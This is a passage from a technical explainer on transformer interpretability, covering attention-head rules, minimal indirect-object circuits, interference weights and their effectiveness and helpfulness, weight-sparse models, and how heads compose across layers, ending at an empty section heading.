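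The method uses one set of features for the head's input and another for its output. For an output feature with direction $u$ and input features with directions $d_q$ (at the destination) and $d_k$ (at the source), it computes two scores:

$$\text{attention score}(q,k) = d_q^T W_Q^T W_K\, d_k , \qquad \text{value score}(k) = d_k^T W_V^T u .$$

These correspond to entries of the QK and OV tables, with features in place of tokens. In the first layer, most input features represent particular tokens, so we can state the rules in words.

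A skip-gram rule arises when a source feature strongly attracts the query and has a high value score. In Friedman and colleagues' example, a Canadian city followed later by "speaks" activates a feature that promotes "English". An absence rule arises when another source feature, called a distractor, attracts the same query but has a low or negative value score. "Montreal" would be a distractor here, because the language is then more likely to be French. The output feature therefore depends on a Canadian city being present and Montreal being absent.

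A counting rule arises when several tokens of both kinds share the attention. Suppose the text has $n$ tokens with attention score $s$ and value score $v$, and $m$ distractors with attention score $s'$ and value score $-w$. If the other tokens have value scores of zero and $R$ is the sum of their exponentiated scores, the feature receives

$$\frac{n\,e^{s} v - m\,e^{s'} w}{n\,e^{s} + m\,e^{s'} + R} .$$

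The autoencoder sets negative results to zero. If $s = s'$ and $v = w$, the feature is active exactly when $n$ is greater than $m$, so the head compares two counts. If $s'$ is greater than $s$ by 3, a single distractor outweighs up to 20 of the other tokens, because $e^3$ is about 20.1, and the head in effect follows an absence rule. Absence and counting rules therefore differ only in the sizes of the scores.

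A head can also count a word's occurrences without distractors if it has a resting token. When the resting token's score is 5 above the word's, one occurrence gets 0.7% of the attention and two get 1.3% together, so the effect nearly doubles. When the word's score is instead 10 above the resting token's, one occurrence already gets almost all the attention and further ones add almost nothing, so the head only detects whether the word is present. Friedman and colleagues found a feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small that tended to activate more strongly when "games" appeared several times.

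One absence rule involves web addresses. A feature in the first layer normally activates on "com" after an earlier "://", but stays inactive if the text also contains "twitter". The value score is 0.119 for "://" and −0.007 for "twitter", and the attention scores from "com" are 0.079 and 0.097 per unit of activation, respectively. "Twitter" barely lowers the feature directly. It works mainly by taking attention away from "://", as B does in the exclusive-or task. Someone who looked only at texts that activate the feature might conclude that it detects web addresses in general, because texts with "twitter" would be missing from the sample.

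### Extracting the rules and testing them

The input dictionary has 24,576 features, so there are about 600 million possible pairs of query and key features. The method selects the 100 key features with the highest value scores for the output feature, and then the 100 query features with the highest attention scores for each of those key features. This leaves 10,000 candidate pairs, which Friedman and colleagues rank in two ways.

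- The weight-based ranking multiplies each pair's attention score by the key's value score. It uses no text at this stage.
- The gradient-based ranking multiplies each pair's attention score by a mask that equals 1. It then calculates how sensitive the output feature is to a small change in the mask, averaged over a small set of training texts.

A pair that never occurs together in those texts can come first in the weight-based ranking, but its gradient is zero. The gradient also reflects competition between tokens, but it understates the importance of pairs whose key already gets nearly all the attention, because of the softmax saturation described earlier.

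To test the rules, Friedman and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 2,048 features on the output of every attention head and drew 100 features at random for each head. They searched 50,000 stretches of text, each 64 tokens long, for the places where each feature was most active, and added an equal number of random places where it was inactive. (The main text gives 100 examples of each kind per feature, and the appendix gives 150.) The rules predict that a feature is active if the text contains at least one of the selected pairs. This prediction uses only skip-gram rules and ignores competition, so it tests how well separate rules predict when a feature is active.

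Precision is the share of predicted activations that are real, and recall is the share of real activations that the rules predict. The study plots both but doesn't state the values in its text. Recall rises with more rules. The gradient-based ranking reaches higher recall with fewer rules but has lower precision. Friedman and colleagues conclude that around 100 skip-gram rules describe most features well. Features in later layers need more rules, and the rules describe them less well.

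This result gives some support to separate rules, but the test is easy to pass. According to the study's appendix, a random inactive text rarely resembles the active ones, so the rules have few chances to wrongly predict an activation. Separate rules should fail on texts that contain both a skip-gram pattern and a distractor, but random sampling seldom includes such texts.

The study looks for absence rules separately. For each output feature, it takes the strongest query-key pair and checks for a distractor, which is another key that has a higher attention score with the same query and a negative value score. The paper gives different figures for how many features have a distractor: over a quarter in the first layer according to the abstract, over a third of skip-gram features in the introduction, and a majority of skip-gram features in the results. Distractors become more common in later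 layers.

These shares are calculated from the weights, and the criterion is lenient. With thousands of keys to choose from, it may be easy to find one with a higher attention score and a slightly negative value score, even if that key hardly ever appears in the same text. In real text, 5% to 25% of the examples with the skip-gram pattern also contained the distractor, and the feature's average activation was lower in these examples.

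For features in the first layer, Friedman and colleagues also inserted a distractor word at the beginning of texts that contained the pattern. The feature's activation fell further with each added copy of the distractor. Any added word should cause part of this drop because, by the lemma in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, an added token can only reduce the weights of the tokens already there. Inserting neutral words for comparison would show how much of the drop is specific to the distractor.

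One could extend this approach to every layer of an attention-only model by writing each layer's rules in terms of the previous layer's. The list would grow longer and the rules more complex, with patterns such as "A ... B ... C, then D". In a model with MLP layers, the same procedure gives only an approximate and incomplete description.

### Two heads that identify an indirect object

*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* examines how heads divide a task in models small enough to inspect completely. In "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary", the name that appears only once. The study reduces such sentences to a start marker, two different names, a repetition of either name and a middle marker. The model must then predict the name that was not repeated, which is "Mary" for "John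 Mary John". With six names there are 60 possible sequences, and every training batch contained all of them.

The models have one layer, no normalisation and a residual stream of eight dimensions. With a single head, the model gave each of the two names in the text a probability of about 50%, because the head attended about equally to the first two names and raised the logit of each. With two heads of half the size, and so the same number of parameters, the model solved all 60 sequences.

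One copying head isn't enough, partly because in a one-layer model the attention score for the first "John" can't depend on which name comes later. For "John Mary Mary", the head would have to attend more to "John" than to both occurrences of "Mary" together. For "John Mary John", it would have to attend more to "Mary" than to both occurrences of "John" together. The first case requires more weight on the first "John" than on the first "Mary", and the second requires the opposite. A head that suppresses names could choose correctly between "John" and "Mary", but it would make the four names that aren't in the text more likely than either.

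Combining a copying head with a suppressing one avoids the problem. Suppose one head attends equally to the first two names and adds 4 to the logit of each, while another attends to the third name and subtracts 4 from its logit. The answer then has a logit of 4 and all the other names have 0. Both attention patterns depend only on position, so the task by itself doesn't require source tokens to compete. But rules that ignore position can't solve the task, because they would count the repeated name twice and the answer once.

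The trained model is similar but less tidy. Its first head attends to the first two names almost regardless of which names they are, and outputs a vector that points mostly along the sum of their embeddings. The second head's output points mostly along the correct name's embedding minus the repeated name's, with some of the sum mixed in. The two heads' contributions to the correct name's logit therefore add up, while their contributions to the repeated name's logit largely cancel.

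On average, the second head puts half its attention on the third name and almost a quarter on each of the first two. When the average is taken separately for each type of sequence, the attention goes to the third name and whichever of the first two is the answer. According to the study, this suggests that the head finds the relevant tokens. Yet in a one-layer model, the ratio between the weights on the first two names must be the same in "John Mary John" and "John Mary Mary", because each of those two names gets the same score in both sequences.

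The averages are possible only if the head scores some names higher than others. Suppose that it scores "John" far above "Mary" and also gives the third position a higher score. It then attends to the latest "John" in every sequence with these two names. Averaged over both orders of the names, half the attention goes to the third name and most of the rest to the answer, even though the head never detects which name appears once. Finding out what the trained head does therefore requires examining individual sequences instead of the averages.

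The eigenvalues of the OV matrices support the description of the two heads. The first head's eigenvalues are all positive, which gives it a copying score of 1. Half of the second head's eigenvalues are positive and the other half are complex with negative real parts. This gives it a score of 0.55 and is consistent with a mixture of copying and suppression.

The same formula applied to the QK matrices gives −0.06 for the first head and −0.65 for the second. The most negative eigenvalue is −5.2 for the first head and about −17.5 for the second. The study interprets this as stronger suppression in the second head's attention. These numbers are harder to relate to the task because they summarise attention from every possible destination, and only the scores from the middle marker, where the model makes its prediction, affect the answer.

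A version of the two-head model trained without position information was right about 70% of the time. A model with two layers of one head each also scored perfectly, but did so differently, with its second head using the first head's output. Removing that output from the second head's queries lowered accuracy by about 100 percentage points, removing it from the values by 93 and from the keys by 27. The study used only one sentence structure of fixed length for all of these models, and it does not show how well the two-head solution would work on longer or more varied sentences.

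## Finding which weights matter on real text

Researchers have to measure what each weight does on text to separate the connections that improve predictions from those that do nothing or make them worse. Listing a table's largest entries doesn't show which are which.

### By-products of a narrow residual stream

Suppose a model should raise the logit of each of three tokens when that token itself is the input, and leave the other two alone. The ideal table is the 3 by 3 identity matrix, which has rank 3. If the residual stream has only two dimensions, the table's rank is at most 2, so it can't be the identity. One compromise places the three tokens' vectors 120 degrees apart and uses the same vectors to embed and unembed:

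$$W^T W = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & -0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 1 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & -0.5 & 1 \end{bmatrix} .$$

The task requires only the diagonal entries. The entries of −0.5 exist because the vectors overlap, and with a third dimension they could all be zero.

Researchers call this packing of many directions into few dimensions superposition, and they call the useless or harmful entries interference weights. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes the general case, in which a virtual weight picks up a contribution from every overlapping direction in proportion to the overlap. The cosine between two random directions in 256 dimensions typically has a magnitude of about 0.06, but the largest of 4,096 such cosines usually exceeds 0.2. A trained model's vectors aren't random, but 4,096 of them still can't all be perpendicular in 256 dimensions. An accidental connection can therefore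 be larger than a weak but useful one.

In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) showed the effect in small networks that pass 100 features through 20 dimensions. They trained two copies from different random starting points. The weights the task required were clearly positive in both copies, while the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other. In a more complex version, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, useful weights and interference weights overlapped in size, so no size cut-off could separate them. Olah et al. ask readers to treat the results of this informal note as preliminary.

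The note also compares definitions of interference. One defines it as the gap between the observed weight and the ideal weight that the model approximates. Another classifies each weight by how much the loss changes when the weight is removed. In the three-token example, every entry of −0.5 is interference under the gap definition, but under the loss definition the classification depends on whether those entries ever affect a prediction.

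### One model written as 331 million weights

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) use the loss-based definition to look for interference weights in a trained transformer. Their model has one layer, with four attention heads of 64 dimensions each followed by an MLP with 1,024 neurons. The residual stream has 256 dimensions and the vocabulary has 4,096 tokens. The model has no normalisation or biases, so the products of its weight matrices need no corrections. It was trained on about 98 million tokens of English text and code, and was still improving when training ended.

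The MLP layer prevents a full expansion into tables, and its neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Turner and colleagues therefore replace it with a transcoder, a separate network trained to reproduce the MLP layer's output from its input using a larger set of 4,096 features, only a few of which are active at a time. They add back whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce, so the model's predictions stay the same, but they don't attribute this remainder to any weight.

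Every connection then belongs to one of six families. The inputs are the 4,096 tokens and the 1,024 positions. Positions count as inputs because this model adds a position vector to the residual stream.

| Family | What it connects | Weights (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens→Logits | Current token or position to next token (direct path) | 21.0 |
| Tokens→Features | Current token or position to transcoder feature | 21.0 |
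| Features→Logits | Transcoder feature to next token | 16.8 |
| QK | Destination to source, for each head | 104.9 |
| Tokens→OV→Logits | Source to next token, for each head | 83.9 |
| Tokens→OV→Features | Source to transcoder feature, for each head | 83.9 |

The last three families concern attention and contain 82% of the virtual weights. QK and Tokens→OV→Logits are the QK and OV circuits from earlier, with positions added. Tokens→OV→Features exists only because the model has an MLP layer. Altogether, the model's 2.9 million parameters become 331,350,016 virtual weights.

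### Effectiveness

Effectiveness measures how much a weight changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse. A standard measure of such a change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities with and without the weight. It is the average of $\ln(p/p')$ over the candidates, weighted by $p$, where $p$ is a candidate's probability in the full model and $p'$ its probability after the weight's removal. Turner and colleagues estimate it with a formula based on the Fisher information, which describes how sensitive the probabilities are to small changes in the logits:

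$$\text{effectiveness}(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}_p(a)\big] .$$

Here $a$ is the list of amounts the weight adds to each logit at one position. $\mathrm{Var}_p$ is the variance of these amounts across the candidate next tokens, weighted by their probabilities, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over all positions in the text. A weight that adds the same amount to every logit has zero variance, as it should, because it doesn't change the probabilities.

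If a weight affects only the logit of candidate $j$, the formula becomes

$$\text{effectiveness}(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\, w^2\, \mathbb{E}\big[s^2\, p_j (1 - p_j)\big] .$$

The factor $s$ is the activity of the source. On the direct path, $s$ is 1 when the source token is the current token and 0 otherwise. For an entry in an OV table, $s$ is the head's total attention to the source token.

Suppose only "T" and "E" can follow "IN", each with a probability of 0.5, and a weight on the direct path adds 0.5 to the logit of "T". The formula gives $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.5^2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5$, or 0.031 nats. Removing the weight lowers the probability of "T" to 0.38, and the exact KL divergence is also 0.031 nats. Now suppose "T" has a probability of 0.01 and the weight is 1. The estimate is $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 1^2 \times 0.01 \times 0.99$, or 0.005 nats. The weight is twice as large, but its estimated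 effect is less than a sixth of the first one's because "T" is so unlikely.

The average over text also includes every position where "IN" is not the current token. If "IN" occurs once in a thousand tokens, the effectiveness in the first case falls from 0.031 to 0.000031. A weight can therefore be ineffective because its source is rare, its target is implausible wherever the source occurs, or the weight is small.

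A QK weight changes the logits only by moving attention. If a source token has attention weight $A_j$ and we remove an amount $u$ from its score, the head's contribution to a logit changes by

$$-\,\frac{A_j (1 - e^{-u})}{1 - A_j (1 - e^{-u})}\,(o_j - \bar{o}) ,$$

where $o_j$ is the token's OV entry for the candidate and $\bar{o}$ is the average entry weighted by attention, as in the earlier gradient formula. In the six-token example "keep it in", removing the score of 3 for "keep" lowers the logit of "mind" by $6.36 \times 0.18$, or 1.15. If all three source tokens had the same OV entry, the change would be zero however large the QK weight was. In their own model, Turner and colleagues also include the effect of moved attention on the transcoder's features. The formula is exact only if the token occurs once in the text.

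### Helpfulness

Helpfulness is the average change in loss when a weight is removed. A positive value means that the loss rises without the weight, so the weight improves the predictions. A negative value means that the weight makes them worse. For a weight that affects only the logit of candidate $j$,

$$\text{helpfulness}(w) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\ln\!\big(1 - p_j(1 - e^{-sw})\big) + s w\, \mathbf{1}_{j = t}\Big] ,$$

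where $\mathbf{1}_{j=t}$ is 1 if $j$ is the token that came next and 0 otherwise.

In the example with equal probabilities and a weight of 0.5, removing the weight raises the loss by 0.28 nats where "T" comes next and lowers it by 0.22 nats where "E" comes next. If each token follows "IN" half the time, removing the weight raises the average loss by 0.03 nats, so the weight is helpful. If "T" follows 30% of the time and "E" 70%, removing it lowers the average loss by 0.07 nats, so the weight is harmful. Its effectiveness is 0.031 in both cases, because effectiveness is calculated from the model's probabilities and doesn't depend on which token came next.

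Most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, so it takes a lot of text to tell whether a weight helps or hurts on average. Measuring helpfulness takes little compute for the three families of weights that feed the logits directly, but a lot for the others. Turner and colleagues therefore computed effectiveness for all 331 million weights, on about 537 million tokens, and estimated helpfulness for random samples of weights on a billion tokens.

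### The weights from "IN"

The model can complete the capitalised word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the name of a neurotransmitter, by predicting "E" after "IN". The direct, attention and MLP paths all make a fairly high contribution to "E", but each contributes more to another token. The direct path contributes most to " Mrs", the attention path to "ely" and the MLP path to "ATION".

The largest direct-path weight from "IN", leaving out the position vector, raises the logit of "utions". It is at the top of the column for "IN" in the direct path's table, but "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever the weight changes a prediction, it moves probability to a wrong token, so its helpfulness is negative.

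Ranking by effectiveness instead puts "T" first and "E" second, and the other top entries are also capital letters or capitalised fragments that could plausibly follow "IN". In the training text, "T" does follow "IN" more often than "E" does. The "utions" weight is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN", because other paths keep the probability of "utions" low. For example, if one target has a probability of 0.0001 and another has a probability of 0.2, a weight to the first would have about 1/700 of the effectiveness of a weight to the second, even if it were 1.5 times as large.

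This example involves only tokens and logits, so imperfect transcoder features can't be the cause. The same thing would happen in an attention-only model, which has the same kind of direct path.

Some large weights are quite helpful. For a transcoder feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights raise the logits of Chinese punctuation and of the bytes that begin Chinese characters. Another feature responds mainly to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, but its largest weights promote tokens in Arabic script. Ranking by effectiveness moves these weights down the list, though other harmful weights remain among the more effective ones.

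Reading one family of weights at a time can also mislead. One feature is strongly active only on newline tokens, mostly in repeated declarations in computer code. Its largest positive weights in the Tokens→Features family come from positions, but the positions that arrive through attention cancel nearly all of their effect, leaving a roughly constant amount. The newline token itself has only a weak positive weight, and other whitespace tokens have the strongest negative ones. Attention to earlier code tokens such as "public" activates the feature. Other whitespace tokens attend to similar words as newlines do, so the negative weights are needed to keep the feature inactive on them. The newline and whitespace weights rank near the top by both effectiveness and helpfulness.

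### How many weights one can remove

Turner and colleagues found that, across the whole model, effectiveness separated helpful weights from harmful ones better than size did, though only at the top of the ranking. The least effective weights had almost no effect on the loss, and moderately effective weights were a mix of helpful and harmful. The most effective weights in the sample were all helpful, and in each family they were at least ten times as effective as any harmful weight. Training strongly corrects a harmful weight that often changes predictions, but does little to correct one that barely affects the output.

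The team then removed weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text:

| Share removed | Weights left (millions) | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 99 | 0.011 |
| 85% | 50 | 0.070 |

The full model's loss was 3.38 nats, so these increases are small. Removing the smallest weights first was worse at every level. Even after an 85% cut, 50 million weights remain, about 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. Predictions were much worse with only 1% of the virtual weights, close to the original number of parameters.

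A better ranking could allow more weights to be removed, so the team measured how many weights are helpful at all. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive mean helpfulness and 12.7% had no effect. The 47.6% is weak evidence on its own, because about half of any set of negligible weights would have a positive mean by chance. Counting only weights whose 95% confidence interval excluded zero still left tens of percent of the sample, though with a billion tokens even a tiny effect can be statistically significant.

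A less strict criterion keeps only enough weights to preserve most of the total positive helpfulness. Keeping 90% of this total would take about 2.4% of the weights, or 8 million, and keeping 99% would take 13.6%, or 45 million. These estimates add up the effects of removing weights one at a time, but removing many together can have a different effect, for example when some weights are redundant.

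Turner and colleagues conclude that filtering alone won't produce a readable model with tokens, positions and transcoder features as the units. Many of the remaining weights are useful, so removing interference can't make the list short. They suspect that different units would shorten it. Suppose a model uses the rule that tokens which end a word precede tokens which begin one. With 1,000 tokens of the first kind and 2,000 of the second, the direct path's table needs two million entries for this rule. With the two groups as units, it needs only one entry and a list of each group's members. Each of the four heads may also do several unrelated jobs. Learned decompositions of the parameters are one way to search for better units.

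Filtering works better in a toy model, where the units are known to suit the task. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) learned a ranking of the virtual weights in a toy model with 128 features. Keeping only the top-ranked weights gave a lower loss than keeping them all, because it removed harmful interference and preserved the connections needed for the task.

### Training with few weights from the start

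The alternative to filtering is to train a model with few nonzero weights. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this at OpenAI with GPT-2-style models trained on Python code. Most had eight layers, each with attention and an MLP, and a residual stream of 2,048 dimensions. After every training step, the researchers set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. The models also had a full table of bigram scores, which served much the same purpose as the direct path, so the sparse weights could encode other rules.

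Gao and colleagues tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of components that kept the loss below a target, replacing every other component's output with its average. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary, dense models with the same loss on general text.

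The circuit for closing a string has nine connections. An MLP layer computes two numbers at the opening quotation mark. The first indicates that a quotation mark is present, and the second indicates which kind it is. A later attention head uses the first number in its keys to find the quotation mark and the second in its values to copy the kind. The circuit's components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so one can see most of what else they might do.

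Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One of its heads gives equal attention to all tokens and so computes the share that are opening brackets. Two opening brackets among 40 tokens give the same share as one among 20, so the model should treat a long nested list like a short flat one and close it with only one bracket. The model did make this mistake on long lists that the researchers hadn't used to find the circuit, and so did dense models of similar ability.

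In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao describes sparse weights as a very direct way to make sure there are no interference weights. But some concepts in his team's models were still spread over several components that also did other work. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and don't expect the method to reach the most capable models.

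### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

A small circuit with a low loss can still work differently from the model. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the experiment on two-layer models with MLP layers, trained on simple stories. The sparse models had residual streams of 1,024 to 4,096 dimensions, and between 1 in 500 and 1 in 64 of their weights were nonzero. All the sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on two of the three tasks, but only two of them did on the third.

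One of the tasks was to predict "he" or "she" after sentences such as "when mia was at the park,". The original model relied on a head that attended strongly from the last token to the name. In the extracted circuit, the same head attended equally to every token. The circuit still predicted the right pronoun because it kept only the value components that responded to names, so the other tokens added almost nothing.

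Drori also searched for a circuit for a nonsense version of the task, in which the model should predict "when" after sentences with a female name and "is" after sentences with a male name. The model had never learned this rule, but the search still found a circuit with a loss below 0.05 nats. That circuit had about 30 components, while the real task needed about 10. With enough components to choose from, removing some of them can produce behaviour that the intact model doesn't have.

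A third test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", where the next word should be "him", referring to Leo. In the texts used for the search, the two people always had different genders, so a circuit could succeed by predicting the pronoun that doesn't match the second name. Many of the circuits found in 77 successful searches did this and failed when both names had the same gender. The original model was right on 81% of those same-gender sentences.

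Drori replaced removed components with zero, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages. Using zero usually gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. Drori concludes that the problem is the method for extracting circuits, and that the results provide little evidence about sparse training itself.

### Describing single weights

One can study what each weight does across all text without extracting circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) describes an automated, four-step way to do this.

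1. Set one weight to zero and find the positions where the predictions change most.
2. Give these passages to a language model, which writes up to 100 candidate descriptions of when the weight matters. Each is a short Python function that is true or false at any position.
3. Remove the weight everywhere except where a description is true, then everywhere except where it is false, and measure the loss each time.
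4. Keep the best description and test it on new text.

Suppose removing a weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.0004 nats, and restoring it only where the description is true reduces that rise to 0.0001. The description then accounts for 75% of the effect. A description passes if it accounts for at least 75%, if restoring the weight only at the other positions recovers at most 25%, and if it is true at no more than half of all positions. The last condition excludes descriptions that succeed by covering nearly every position. A random choice of half the positions would account for only about 50% of the effect.

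The abstract gives the share of weights in sparse models with a single short description that identifies their use as 12 to 31%. The detailed results depend on how strict the test is:

| Model | Passed on one new sample of text | Passed reliably across ten |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse, Python | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse, two layers | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense, two layers | 9.0% | 1.5% |
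| Pythia-70m, dense, 70 million parameters | 5.0% | 0.4% |

These are shares of the nonzero weights. All four models have MLP layers. The gap between sparse and dense models persisted across thresholds and whichever of four language models wrote the descriptions, although the choice of language model changed the rates by up to 30 percentage points. Weights with larger effects on the loss passed more often. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with an effect of at least 0.0001 nats passed reliably.

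One weight in the Python model mattered almost only at the words "import" and "from", and that description accounted for its entire effect. Another prevented the model from closing a string too early. No description based on the current token alone worked, because a quotation mark can either open or close a string. With access to the eight preceding tokens, the language model found a description that passed. A weight whose role depends on meaning or on more distant text would probably fail the test even if a person could describe it.

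A description that passes identifies when a weight matters but not what it contributes in those cases. All the sampled weights came from MLP layers, so these rates may not hold for attention weights, whose effects depend on which other tokens the head can attend to.

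## Finding which heads feed which across layers

A second attention layer makes composition possible, because its heads receive what the first layer's heads have added to the residual stream. The path expansion still works for such a model and has separate terms for each way two heads can interact.

### Expanding the logits

Let $g$ stand for a head in the first layer and $h$ for a head in the second. The model is again a product with one factor per step:

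$$T = (\mathrm{Id} \otimes W_U)\Big(\mathrm{Id} \otimes \mathrm{Id} + \sum_h A^h \otimes W_{OV}^h\Big)\Big(\mathrm{Id} \otimes \mathrm{Id} + \sum_g A^g \otimes W_{OV}^g\Big)(\mathrm{Id} \otimes W_E) .$$

Multiplying it out gives

$$\begin{aligned} T = {} & \mathrm{Id} \otimes W_U W_E + \sum_g A^g \otimes W_U W_{OV}^g W_E + \sum_h A^h \otimes W_U W_{OV}^h W_E \\ & + \sum_h \sum_g (A^h A^g) \otimes W_U W_{OV}^h W_{OV}^g W_E . \end{aligned}$$

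The first line contains the direct path and a term for each single head, as in a one-layer model. The second line has a term for each pair of heads, in which $g$ moves information from a source to some position in between and $h$ moves it on to the destination. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head because it has its own attention pattern, $A^h A^g$, and OV matrix, $W_{OV}^h W_{OV}^g$.

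Suppose both heads put 0.8 of their attention on the previous token and 0.2 on the current one. Multiplying the patterns gives the pair a weight of 0.64 on the token two back, 0.32 on the previous token and 0.04 on the current one. The pair therefore works mainly as a head that attends two tokens back, although neither head attends that far by itself.

With twelve heads per layer, the expansion has one direct path, 24 single-head terms and 144 pairs, or 169 terms in all. This is 13 × 13, since a path can go through any one of the twelve heads in each layer or skip the layer. A four-layer model with the same number of heads per layer would have 28,561 terms.

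### Expanding the attention scores

The expansion of the logits takes the attention patterns as given. In the second layer, however, the patterns themselves depend on what the first layer has done, because queries and keys come from the stream after the first layer:

$$x_i^1 = W_E t_i + \sum_g \sum_k A^g_{ik}\, W_{OV}^g W_E\, t_k .$$

Inserting this on both sides of the score $(x_i^1)^T W_{QK}^h\, x_j^1$ gives four kinds of terms:

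| Earlier head on | Table | What the table compares |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side | $W_E^T W_{QK}^h W_E$ | The destination token and the source token |
| Query side | $W_E^T (W_{OV}^g)^T W_{QK}^h W_E$ | A token that $g$ attends to from the destination, and the source token |
| Key side | $W_E^T W_{QK}^h W_{OV}^g W_E$ | The destination token and a token that $g$ attends to from the source |
| Both sides | $W_E^T (W_{OV}^g)^T W_{QK}^h W_{OV}^{g'} W_E$ | A token that $g$ attends to from the destination, and one that $g'$ attends to from the source |

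The earlier heads' attention weights multiply the table entries. For example, a key-side entry is multiplied by $A^g_{jk}$, head $g$'s attention weight from the source $j$ to an earlier token $k$. With twelve heads in the first layer, each second-layer head has 169 of these tables instead of one.

With layer normalisation, the destination's scale multiplies a whole row of scores, while each source's own scale changes its score relative to the others. An exact account must therefore include those scales as well as the first layer's attention patterns.

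### What each kind of composition allows

In Q-composition, a later head uses an earlier head's output in its queries, so what it attends to can depend on tokens other than the current one. In the indirect-object example "John Mary John", an earlier head can copy the third name to the final marker. The later head's query then contains that name, so its attention score for the first "John" can depend on it, which is impossible in a one-layer model.

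K-composition feeds the earlier head's output into the later head's keys, so the later head can attend to a source token based on what came before that token. Induction heads, covered in the next section, rely on this.

V-composition feeds the earlier head's output into the later head's values, which changes what the later head passes on but not its attention pattern. It corresponds to the pair terms in the logits, so it stays linear when the attention patterns are frozen. Q- and K-composition change where the later head attends, and no product of two attention patterns can reproduce that effect.

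Elhage and colleagues suspected that virtual heads would matter more in large models, because the number of heads grows in proportion to the number of layers, while the number of pairs of heads grows with the square of the number of layers. A pair might also suit a job too small to justify a full head. A head typically has 64 dimensions for carrying information, far more than a model needs to pass on whether a text is in the first or third person. Pairs can also combine functions, so a head that attends to the subject of a sentence and one that attends to the previous clause could together supply the subject of the previous clause.

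### Scoring composition from the weights

Two heads can also operate independently. A 64-dimensional head reads from and writes to only a twelfth of a 768-dimensional stream at a time, so other heads can use different subspaces. *formalizing composition* describes the strength of composition as the overlap between the subspace that one matrix writes to and the subspace that the next one reads from. Elhage and colleagues measure it as follows.

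1. Take $W_{OV}^g$ for the earlier head. For the later head, take $(W_{QK}^h)^T$ to measure Q-composition, $W_{QK}^h$ for K-composition or $W_{OV}^h$ for V-composition. Call this second matrix $M$.
2. Compute the Frobenius norm of the product, $\|M W_{OV}^g\|_F$.
3. Divide by the norms of the two factors, $\|M\|_F\, \|W_{OV}^g\|_F$, so that large weights alone don't raise the score.
4. Subtract the average score of random matrices of the same shapes.

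For a small example, suppose the residual stream has two components and each head has only one internal dimension. The earlier head takes the second component at its source and writes it to the first component at its destination. The later head uses the second component for its query and the first for its key:

$$W_{OV}^g = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad W_{QK}^h = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad W_{QK}^h W_{OV}^g = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{bmatrix}.$$

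The product has norm 2 and the factors have norms 2 and 1, so the K-composition score is 1. The Q-composition score is 0 because the query doesn't use the component that the earlier head writes to, which makes the product $(W_{QK}^h)^T W_{OV}^g$ zero. Random matrices of this kind have an average score of 0.64, since random directions in a plane overlap a good deal. Subtracting this average gives 0.36 for K-composition and −0.64 for Q-composition.

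In 768 dimensions, random matrices score about $1/\sqrt{768}$, or 0.036. Well-matched heads also have modest scores. If the earlier head writes with equal strength to exactly the 64 dimensions that the later head reads, the score is $1/\sqrt{64}$, or 0.125, before subtraction.

### The error in the original diagram

Elhage and colleagues drew a diagram of these scores for one two-layer model. It showed only K-composition, between one first-layer head that attended mainly to the previous token and some second-layer heads, all of them induction heads. They concluded that most heads in the model played no significant part in composition and were roughly a larger collection of skip-trigram heads.

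The diagram was wrong because the team's software reversed the order of a matrix product before taking its norm, as described earlier. For K-composition, the correct numerator is the first of these expressions, but the software computed the second or an equivalent rearrangement:

$$\big\| (W_Q^h)^T W_K^h\, W_O^g W_V^g \big\|_F , \qquad \big\| W_V^g (W_Q^h)^T\, W_K^h W_O^g \big\|_F .$$

Both expressions contain the factor $W_K^h W_O^g$, which measures whether the later head's keys use what the earlier head writes. The second also contains $W_V^g (W_Q^h)^T$, which is large only if the later head's query comes from the same components of the stream as the earlier head's values.

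In the two-component example, both expressions give 2. If the later head uses the first component for its query as well as its key, the correct expression still gives 2, since the keys haven't changed. The other gives zero, so the software would have hidden this connection.

An induction head meets both conditions because it compares the current token with a token that the previous-token head has moved. The faulty measure therefore picked out induction heads and filtered out most other composition. In the corrected figure, K-composition with the previous-token head is as important as before, but other connections also appear. The main one is between two of the induction heads and a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens instead of just the previous one. Elhage and colleagues had seen similar arrangements in other models. The error affected no other diagram, but the model's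 heads interact more than the original account suggested.

### What a score from the weights misses

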